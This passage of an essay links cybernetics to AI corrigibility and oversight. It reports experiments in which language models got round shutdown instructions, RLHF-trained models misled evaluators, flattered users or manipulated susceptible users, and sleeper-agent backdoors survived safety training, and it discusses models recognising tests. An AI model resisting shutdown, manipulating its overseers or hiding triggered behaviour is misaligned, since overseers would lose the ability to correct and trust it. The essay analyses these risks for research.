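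*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that even an aligned robot can resist shutdown if it has private information. This can happen in the example above if the person errs 10 per cent of the time and the robot sees something she can't, which raises the chance that the action is good from 60 to 95 per cent. The robot then expects a payoff of 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it bypasses her.

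### Newer proposals

The off-switch game works only if the robot is already trying to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a robot to do so a difficult open problem. The paper's method applies to any goal. The agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could block a correction at no cost. It receives that amount when it accepts the correction, so it gains nothing by blocking it.

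*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward can meet all five button requirements in every environment. An agent maximizing one reward may get nothing for shutting down and more for tampering with its reward or causing a disaster that the reward doesn't count. The proposed agent instead has five ranked goals: deferring to the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, this agent always waits for the person's decision. The paper also proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee benefit, because an agent can accept every correction and still do harm overall.

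Elliott Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length, so they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents of this kind in 2026, and Thorstad objects to how much such agents give up. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button. The trained agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects as many coins as possible for whichever length it gets. The loss is justified if the delay would defeat an overseer's decision, but it serves no purpose if nobody minds the agent carrying on.

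Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as its theorists suggest. Thornley's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does better by staying on will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but may still drop it when its owner asks. A request is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the consequences has a reason to comply.

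Experiments give this reply partial support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. But testing whether models obey a shutdown request doesn't show whether they influence people's decisions about making one.

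### When the robot can influence its judge

The basic off-switch game treats the person's error rate as a fact about her that the robot can't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that they left deception and complex interactions over time out of their simple model. To put them back, one has to separate two kinds of error. Suppose she wrongly rejects a good action at rate m and wrongly approves a harmful one at rate f. With the same payoffs as before, she approves a share

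0.6(1 − m) + 0.4f

of proposals, and their average value to her is 6(1 − m) − 4f.

| Good actions rejected | Harmful actions approved | All proposals approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 58% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 70% | 3.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 88% | 3.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

In the bottom row she approves everything and gets a value of 2, the same as she would get from a robot that never asked. The switch still works and the robot always waits for her, but she has no more control than if the robot had disabled the switch.

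A robot trained to win her approval has an incentive to push her down the table, whereas a robot that maximizes the true value to her does not, because each step down leaves her worse off. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, so the question is whether this training makes the ratings less reliable.

### Evidence that AI systems sway their judges

Ratings reward flattery to some extent. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user questioned its answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. The researchers also found that, in data on people's choices between two answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which one they preferred.

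OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how this can get past a company's checks. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users in its trials seemed to like the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update after public complaints exposed the problem, which the ratings had not revealed.

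Training on approval can also make errors harder to catch. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by training models on human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge computer programs or answers about long texts. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to invent or select evidence, and to write hard-to-read programs that passed the simple tests people tried. This is an increase in f without any change in the evaluators, who had a harder job and little time to do it.

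In 2025 experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, about 1,600 people used either a flattering or a less flattering AI model to think through personal conflicts. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The flattering responses therefore distorted people's judgement and raised the ratings that developers might use for training.

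Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with the potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's values or advice in ways they might regret, so some users did notice afterwards, but ratings stayed high when users appeared to have acted on false beliefs. The study couldn't measure anyone's judgement before and after, and only some users leave ratings.

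A small share of easily influenced users may still matter. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. They found that even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A developer who checked a few hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

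None of these studies followed professional overseers for months to see whether they became worse at judging the systems they work with. There is good evidence that training AI on human approval can make people accept bad answers more often, but weaker evidence that contact with AI lastingly impairs people's ability to oversee it.

### Is there a gap?

The 2015 definition of corrigibility already forbade an AI system from manipulating its overseers, so alignment researchers don't need Bateson to alert them to that risk. Carey and Everitt's conditions for human control include keeping the person well enough informed to ask for shutdown when it would help. The gap is in the guarantees, because *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the goal it starts from to keep people informed, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated interaction for later work, although an overseer's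 standards would slip over many interactions.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes furthest, because it makes truthfulness a goal. But its agent counts as truthful if everything it says is true, so it can choose which truths to mention, or say nothing. Its guarantee of benefit also assumes a vigilant overseer, who always stops the agent when the evidence she has seen favours stopping. This assumption allows for an overseer who knows too little, but not for one who has come to trust the agent too much to weigh the evidence properly.

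Bateson's example of Goebbels's spies is more useful here than the conclusion he drew from it. Germans who feared denunciation had good reason to say what the regime wanted to hear, so the more frightening the regime became, the less its spies could learn. An overseer who judges an AI system by the system's own account of its work faces a similar difficulty. Two-way control is harmless in a thermostat because a room can't gain anything by misleading the sensor. It becomes dangerous when the controlled system gains from the controller's mistakes and can cause more of them.

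An overseer's error rate should therefore be measured repeatedly, and her approval rate can't substitute for it. In the example, her approval rate rises from 58 to 70 per cent if she approves 40 per cent of harmful actions instead of 10 per cent, and the average value falls to 3.8. Her approval rate rises by the same amount if her judgement stays the same and the share of good proposals grows from 60 to 75 per cent, but the average value then rises to 6.5.

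To tell these apart, a company can mix proposals already known to be harmful with the real ones and count how many the overseer catches. Airports test security staff similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The planted proposals would have to be as persuasive as the system's current output, since Wen's evaluators did worse at judging output from models trained to convince them. The company could give the same test to people who don't work with the system. If they catch many more planted proposals than the regular overseers do, the company should stop training the system on those overseers' approval until it finds out why.

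## Making people and systems predictable

A company that plants harmful proposals among real ones tests its overseer from the outside, by controlling what she sees and recording what she decides. Testers examine AI models in much the same way. Von Foerster thought this method could reveal very little about anything whose internal state changes, and that institutions respond to this difficulty by making people simpler.

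### Trivial and non-trivial machines

In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) calls a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output. His example turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. There are 24 ways to rearrange four letters. He says that four trials will show which one the machine uses, but three are enough because only one letter is then left for the fourth.

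A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which affects the output and can change with each use. The letter machine becomes non-trivial if it switches between rearrangements as it runs, so that A gives B now and D later. The machine is deterministic, but von Foerster held that such machines are unpredictable for all practical purposes.

Another of his examples, reproduced in *Glanville's 'Black Box'* (Nizami, 2020), is a machine that accepts the letters A, U, S and T, answers 0 or 1, and has two states. In state I it answers A with 0, and U and S with 1. In state II it gives the opposite answers. S also switches the state, but U does not. Entering S twice therefore gives two different answers, and the word USA produces either 111 or 000, depending on the starting state.

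The machine's answer to the letter U reveals its state: 1 means state I, and 0 means state II. Although the machine looks unpredictable, a tester who knows that there are only two states can work out the whole machine in about twenty steps by entering U after each of the other letters to see what that letter did.

### Ashby's box

Von Foerster's favourite evidence was a box that Ashby built in the 1960s, with two switches and two lamps. By von Foerster's account, it had four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby asked his graduate students to find out how it worked, and they were still trying at six the next morning, "pale and green". He then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

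A plain count gives far fewer. Four states with four inputs each make 16 cases, and each case needs one of four outputs and one of four next states, which is 16 options. The number of possible machines is therefore

16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *Frictions*, tried to explain the larger figure. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign an output to each of four inputs, so a machine with about 52 states, each with its own assignment, would have roughly 10¹²⁶ versions. Telephone exchanges used a rotary switch with 52 positions, and Fischer and Cretu suspect Ashby used one too. They built a replica on that basis without opening the original.

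Neither number says how long the students needed. Von Foerster imagined checking one possible machine every microsecond, which would indeed take longer than the age of the universe for the numbers he had in mind. But a single answer can rule out a huge number of possibilities at once, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can pick one object out of a million. Ashby's lamps show one of four patterns, so each answer gives up to two bits of information. Identifying one machine among 2⁶⁴ takes 64 bits, and so at least 32 tests. (Renaming the hidden states makes no difference to behaviour, which lowers the minimum to 31.)

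A real tester would probably need more than the minimum. The replica shows how much depends on knowing the design. It moves forward one position whenever someone flips a switch, whatever the input, so it has only 52 × 4 = 208 entries to record. Someone who knew this could record them all in about four turns of the rotary switch. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes an algorithm that learns to control boxes of this kind.

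### What a tester can find out

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had studied the problem in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His experimenter may enter inputs and record outputs but may not open the machine. Moore proved that an experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and if every state can be reached from every other. Without such a maximum, no experiment is conclusive, because a different machine, perhaps with more states, would have produced the same outputs.

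Moore's method could take an impractically long time. In 1987 Dana Angluin found a faster method for a learner that can reset the machine to its starting state and has a teacher who responds to each wrong theory with a sequence of inputs for which it predicts the wrong output. The learner treats two histories of inputs as leading to the same state until some continuation produces different outputs. The work grows only as a power of the number of states and the length of the teacher's examples, whereas the number of possible machines grows exponentially.

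Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed the need for a reset in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1993). A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended in. In von Foerster's two-state machine, the single letter U is a homing sequence. The learner can use it in place of a reset, but still needs the teacher. Ron and Rubinfeld removed the teacher as well in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997), for machines in which random inputs soon reach every state.

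That last condition excludes what computer scientists call combination locks. Suppose a machine with four buttons outputs 0 until someone makes the right ten presses in order. It has only eleven states, but a tester may have to try 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million. With a combination of twenty presses, the number is about a trillion. Until the tester enters the right sequence, the lock behaves exactly like a machine that can only output 0. Ron and Rubinfeld's learner therefore has no efficient way to estimate how long random inputs take to reach every state, and has to be given that figure in advance.

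Von Foerster's first claim is therefore false as he stated it. A changing internal state doesn't by itself make a machine impossible to analyze. Testing fails when some states are very hard to reach, or when nobody can say how many states there might be.

### From Enigma to language models

In *Circular causality and indeterminism in machines for design*, Fischer (2014) compares the non-trivial machine to Enigma, Germany's Second World War cipher machine. Each keystroke turned a rotor, which changed the code for the next letter. The process was easy to follow for anyone who knew the set-up but baffling to outsiders.

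Enigma is a good comparison, but its history counts against von Foerster's pessimism. The standard army version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible daily settings, more than the number of possible four-state Ashby boxes. Allied codebreakers still found many of the settings, because they knew how the machine was built, could guess some of the words in a message, and noticed that Enigma never encoded a letter as itself.

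A language model with fixed weights and no random sampling is trivial if its input is the whole conversation, but non-trivial if its input is only the latest message. Testers can reset it by starting a new conversation, which gives them one of Angluin's two kinds of help. They don't have the other, because nobody can give them the conversation in which an apparently safe model misbehaves. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is harder to reset, unless testers can restore a saved copy.

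Researchers have deliberately built hidden triggers into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved more generally that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone can plant a backdoor in a model such that no efficient tester who only queries it will find even one input on which it differs from the original.

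Behavioural tests therefore can't rule out a hidden trigger, however many a model passes, so testers also need to look inside. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they could predict, with few errors, when Hubinger's models were about to misbehave by using a simple measurement of internal activity. This is encouraging, but a fault researchers planted themselves may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Looking inside a model also helps less than looking inside Enigma did, because Enigma's designers understood every wire.

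### What schools do to pupils

Von Foerster objected to people making one another trivial, though he had no objection to trivial toasters or cars. His main example was schooling. When a teacher asks when Napoleon was born, "1769" is marked right but "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is marked wrong, although it is the same year. He concluded that tests measure how trivial a pupil has become, and that a pupil with a perfect score is completely predictable.

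A perfect score shows only that the pupil is predictable on the questions in the test. Making people predictable in one respect can make them less predictable in others. A child who reliably answers that two times three is six can go on to do calculations that no teacher has foreseen, and people who spell alike can write one another new sentences.

To support his claim that education narrows the mind, von Foerster cited an experiment in which the psychologist George Miller asked people to sort 36 words by similarity of meaning. Adults grouped nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, while children of about nine grouped words that belong to the same scene. But adults differ from children in more than schooling, so education may not explain the result. Miller also reported that all twenty children put "eat" with "apple", so the children were predictable too, in a different way.

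Fischer also objects that the non-trivial machine is a crude model of a person, because its designer fixes which inputs it can accept and which outputs it can give. In von Foerster's own example, an unspoilt child asked for two times three answers "green", which no arithmetic machine could do unless someone had built that answer in.

Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, extends the worry to AI, which he fears could turn people into trivial machines, meaning machines without any capacity for self-reflection. His definition changes the claim, because von Foerster considered Ashby's box non-trivial even though it can't reflect on itself.

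### Better predictions from different people

Machine learning supplies a mechanism that von Foerster's account of schools lacks. A system rewarded for accurate predictions can earn more reward either by understanding people better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose someone picks music over news 60 per cent of the time, so a system that always predicts music is right 60 per cent of the time. If its recommendations lead her to pick music 90 per cent of the time, the same prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, although the system has learned nothing new about her.

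A reward for engagement also favours changing people, but not necessarily in ways that make them more predictable. A person who keeps checking a feed because it is full of surprises may be very engaged and hard to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied incentives for a learning system to change the data it will later receive. They call any such change auto-induced distributional shift. An ordinary predictor may cause these shifts by accident, but its training doesn't favour them, because it treats each example as given. They showed that training can favour them when developers add an outer loop that compares several learners over a longer period and copies the most successful.

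Krueger and colleagues' basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its future self. If cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point at the next step, a learner that maximizes only its present score will never cooperate. With the outer loop, some learners did cooperate, because those that had improved their future circumstances scored higher and were copied. In a simulated news service, the outer loop similarly produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in the users. Regularly swapping learners between environments removed the incentive in the basic test, since a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

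Some real recommenders are designed to plan ahead. Google researchers reported in 2019 that a version of YouTube's recommender that planned for long-term engagement achieved more of it than a version that considered only the next choice.

### Whose preferences should count?

People's preferences change, and a system can influence them even if it is told to serve those preferences instead of predicting clicks. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

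Suppose a man enjoys novels, which are worth 5 points a month to him, and dislikes gambling videos, which are worth 1. Watching the videos for a month would change his tastes, making the videos worth 9 points a month to him from then on. A system can recommend either novels or videos for three months.

| Preferences that count | Novels | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | 15 | 3 |
| Those he has at each moment | 15 | 19 |
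| Those he ends up with | 15 | 27 |
| Those of the first month, ignoring later months | 5 | 1 |

Counting the viewer's preferences at each moment, or at the end, rewards the system for turning him into a gambling fan. Counting only his initial preferences, or only the first month, prevents this. But the numbers alone can't distinguish gambling videos from piano lessons. If piano lessons replaced the videos and the numbers stayed the same, these safer rules would also stop him from taking up something he may be glad to have learned.

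Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for such situations and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. A particularly strict definition requires a plan to be at least as good as non-interference under every set of preferences the person might have, which would rule out the piano lessons. The comparison shows that the obvious candidates fail, though it does not prove that no better definition exists.

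Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences develop. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and say that people should endorse changes to their preferences on reflection and not be manipulated into them. The distinction helps with the example, since the man may want to become a pianist but not a gambler. But a system can also influence what people endorse on reflection. The proposal also treats alignment as a control problem in which people's preferences are part of what is controlled, so much depends on who sets the limits.

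### Evidence from feeds and writing tools

Recommendation algorithms have had smaller effects in experiments than many people expect. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site that imitated YouTube. They slanted recommendations heavily towards one political side and found little effect on participants' policy views. The exposure was short, so the result doesn't rule out a gradual change in those views.

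Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a small effect on real feeds in the same year. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

A longer experiment suggests why some studies find no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, while those who switched away from it showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its party allegiance or its hostility to the other side. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists,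 whom they kept following after it was switched off. An earlier experiment, which moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election, found no significant effect on political attitudes. It could have missed an earlier change that removing the algorithm did not reverse.

These experiments measured opinions, not whether people became easier to predict. Research on writing tools comes a little closer to measuring predictability. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indian participants towards American styles. But people can become more alike without becoming more predictable from day to day. The researchers also did not test whether the effect lasted once the suggestions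 stopped.

A company could test von Foerster's second claim by keeping a frozen copy of its prediction model. After six months, it would show the same neutral selection to people who had received the system's recommendations and to a randomly chosen group who had not, and use the frozen copy to predict their choices. If the copy had become better at predicting only the first group, the people in that group must have changed, because the model was the same.

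## The observer inside the system and embedded agency

A company can use a frozen model to test people only if those people never see its predictions. If they did, some would follow the predictions and others would defy them, so the predictions would help cause the choices they were supposed to predict. Von Foerster thought every observer is in a similar position, and that scientists follow a rule that hides this.

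### The case against the outside observer

In his 1979 paper, von Foerster described objectivity as the rule that an observer's properties must not enter the description of what he observes. He called the rule nonsense because a person needs properties, such as the ability to see and speak, to describe anything. He also rejected subjectivity as a replacement, since he thought that denying a nonsensical statement only produces another one. He wanted scientists to ask what properties an observer has.

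Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, suggested that scientists keep the rule against including observers in their own descriptions because they fear the paradoxes that can arise when observers describe themselves, such as "I am a liar". He also thought the rule relieves scientists of responsibility, since nobody blames a copying machine for what it copies.

His argument works only against an extreme version of the rule. Scientists who ask for objectivity usually mean that a result shouldn't depend on which competent person obtained it, and they often achieve this by studying the observer. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for timing the passage of stars about eight-tenths of a second later than he did himself. Friedrich Bessel later found that experienced astronomers also differed from one another. Astronomers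 then began to measure these differences and correct for them.

People who test language models make similar corrections. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that tests of AI help shape what they appear to measure. For example, small changes in the wording of a question about family drew very different answers from Google's LaMDA. Her own benchmark therefore averages over several wordings. But a model, unlike a star being timed, might change its answers because it recognises that it is being tested, and averaging won't correct for that. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

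Von Foerster also held that no evidence can settle whether he is "apart from" the universe or part of it, so each person has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. But evidence can help show whether a particular prediction affects its own outcome. Predicting that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money, whereas predicting an eclipse doesn't move the moon. A forecaster could measure this influence by publishing a random selection of predictions, keeping the rest secret, and comparing the outcomes.

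### Who sets the purpose?

Von Foerster credited the British cybernetician Gordon Pask with a related distinction. In a first-order analysis, the observer enters the system by setting the system's purpose. In a second-order analysis, he enters it by setting his own purpose. A landlord sets the system's purpose when he decides that a thermostat should hold 20 degrees. He sets his own when he decides what he wants from the building, and whether saving fuel is worth having chilly tenants. Von Foerster concluded that people who don't set their own purposes will have them set by somebody else, and will then excuse what they do by saying that they only obeyed orders.

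This is advice for people. An AI system that insisted on setting its own purpose would not be corrigible. Pask's distinction is more useful when applied to the system's overseers. If a company lets a reviewer check only whether an AI system has met its target, she has no way to report that the target is wrong.

The distinction doesn't explain how to tell whether a thing has a purpose of its own, a question that the 1943 definition of purpose also left to interpretation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experiment. They count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to look for cheese. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability

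0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left instead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. The experimenter still chooses which variables to change, how long to allow for learning, and whether to include the designers, but two experimenters who agree on those choices should get the same answer.

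### Does the observer invent the world?

Von Foerster sometimes went further and said that observers invent what they think they discover. This claim is open to the objection that it is relativist and makes any description as good as any other.

Von Foerster argued that order and disorder are our inventions because language is. He measured order by how short a description can be, and this length depends on the language used. For example, the digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 look random, but they are in alphabetical order when spelled out in English.

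Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had shown in the 1960s that language matters less than this example suggests. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in programming language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both are general-purpose languages, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program in A that runs programs written in B. This length doesn't depend on x. For ten digits, c may be far longer than the digits themselves, so the choice of language can decide whether they look orderly. For a billion digits, c hardly matters. The first billion digits of pi have a short description in every ordinary programming language, and a billion random digits almost certainly have one in none.

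The neuroscientist Karl Pribram raised a simpler objection after one of von Foerster's lectures. He asked why his experiments surprise him if we invent order. Von Foerster answered that Pribram was inventive enough to invent his surprises too. This answer is weak, because someone who invents his results could presumably invent ones that agree with his theory.

The mathematician Louis Kauffman gives a better reply. In *On the Cybernetics of Fixed Points*, he concedes that the idea of observers creating the worlds they perceive looks at first like solipsism, then like a tautology, and needs something more. In *Eigenform*, he says that this way of thinking emphasizes how the observer's own activity helps make objects appear stable, without denying an underlying reality. That answers the charge of relativism but gives up most of the claim that we invent the world.

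### Stable results of repeated operations

In 1976, for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday, von Foerster presented a mathematical idea about what objects are. A creature's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Von Foerster suggested that an object, such as a chair, is whatever stays the same as this cycle repeats.

His simplest example is the rule "divide by two and add one". Starting from 4, it gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, and starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, which the rule leaves unchanged. He called such a value an eigenvalue. Mathematicians usually call it a fixed point, and use "eigenvalue" for a related idea in linear algebra.

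If you take the square root of any positive number repeatedly, the results approach 1. Zero is also its own square root, but starting even slightly above it leads to 1. For example, starting from 0.0001, the sequence runs 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and upwards. Repeated fourth roots also lead to 1, so someone who sees only the final value can't tell which operation produced it.

Some operations never settle on a stable value. Von Foerster asked which numbers, written as words, would make "This sentence has … letters" true, and found that thirty-one and thirty-three both work. No number works for "This sentence is composed of … letters". If you write "thirty-nine", the sentence has 41 letters, and if you correct this to "forty-one", it has 39.

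The operation "remove any minus sign" leaves every positive number unchanged, so eigenvalues are not always separate points, contrary to von Foerster's claim. Kauffman points out that every repeated operation has a fixed point if it is treated abstractly enough, which he finds both enlightening and frustrating. The fixed point of "add one" is an endless nest of additions rather than a number. These examples show that a repeated operation can produce something stable, but not that chairs arise this way.

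### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasting can be a repeated operation of the same kind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when decisions based on them change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default will charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a school predicts how many days a pupil will miss next term, and teachers pay less attention to pupils with high predictions, who then miss more. For one such pupil,

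days missed = 2 + 0.5 × prediction.

The school first predicts 0 and then retrains its model every term, which here means predicting the previous term's outcome. The table shows results for a factor of 1.5 as well as 0.5.

| Term | Prediction, factor 0.5 | Prediction, factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 16.25 |
| Much later | 4 | Grows until the term runs out of days |

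If the factor is a, the stable prediction is 2/(1 − a), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by a. With a factor of 1.5, the stable prediction is −4 days, and retraining moves predictions away from it, just as taking repeated square roots of a small positive number moves it away from zero. If people defied forecasts, a would be negative and predictions would alternate above and below the stable value, converging on it only if a were above −1.

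Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Let γ measure how sharply the model's error rises, at the least, as the model moves away from the best fit. Let β be a limit on how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

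ε < γ/β.

For squared error in the school example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds when the factor is between −1 and 1. If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Why a stable prediction may be a bad one

If the school's model predicts that the pupil will miss 4 days, the pupil misses 4, and the prediction is accurate. If it predicts 0, the pupil misses only 2, although the prediction is wrong. Retraining leads the model to predict 4, which is accurate but results in worse attendance. A school that checked only the model's accuracy would see no problem.

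A stable prediction may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance that a patient keeps an appointment is 0.45 + 0.3f, where f is the clinic's forecast.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The first forecast is stable. The second is too high, but it makes patients more likely to come and therefore easier to predict, which improves accuracy by more than the error reduces it. Retraining would never arrive at the second forecast, because only 67.5 per cent of patients came and retraining would lower the forecast in response, but a system rewarded for long-run accuracy could arrive at it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models lie close together when predictions only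 weakly influence outcomes.

People argued about such forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can be accurate even though people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts from data, no matter how abruptly people react. This is often no harder than ordinary prediction.

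The method may have to choose its forecasts at random. Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast puts its chance below 50 per cent. Then no single forecast can be right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9 and 50 per cent, the event happens half the time, which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

Perdomo also shows that accuracy in this sense is a low standard. Suppose a party goes ahead if the forecast probability is above 50 per cent, doesn't if it is below, and has an even chance if it is 50 per cent. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent will be right on average in the long run. Yet the average squared error, 0.25, is the worst possible here, since a forecast of either 0 or 100 per cent would come true every time. Judging from the records alone, the forecaster would seem to be predicting coin tosses without influencing them.

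So economists had asked the question and obtained the first results more than twenty years before von Foerster's paper on eigenvalues. He applied the same mathematics to perception.

### Can a part report on the whole?

Bateson used the example of a television set to argue that consciousness can't cover the whole mind. No set could show on its screen everything happening in its own parts, because the parts that produced this report would need further parts to report on them.

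A system can contain a complete description of its own design, despite Bateson's regress. For example, anyone who obeys this instruction will write out the whole instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". It avoids the regress by using the same words once as an order and once as material to copy. Programmers write programs that print their own complete text in the same way. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a member of the Macy group, designed a self-reproducing machine on this principle. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy.

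The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a more general result in 1938. His recursion theorem states that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is some program e that behaves as f(e) does. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text. Von Foerster wanted a theory of the brain that could explain how a brain could write that theory. Kleene's theorem shows that this sort of circularity need not lead to paradox, though it doesn't supply the theory he wanted.

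Bateson was closer to the truth about a system's momentary state. A machine with 20 switches has 2²⁰ (about a million) states. If it uses five of the switches as a display, the display can show only 2⁵ (32) patterns, so on average 32,768 states share each pattern. The display can identify the state only if the other switches never vary independently of it. A machine with enough memory can record its state and report it later, but by then it will be in a different state.

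This limit causes few problems by itself. A driver doesn't need to know the position of every molecule of petrol, because the fuel gauge is enough.

### Can a system predict itself?

Complete self-prediction fails for a different reason. Suppose a procedure is meant to predict whether any program will print 0 or 1. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer write a program that applies this procedure to its own text and then prints the opposite. Whatever the procedure predicts about this program will be wrong. More computing power won't help, because the program contains the procedure.

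The argument rules out a perfect predictor of all programs, but many programs can predict themselves, such as one that prints "I will print 7" and then prints 7. The speed of prediction is also limited. No method can predict every program substantially faster than the program runs, because a program could run the method on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what was predicted.

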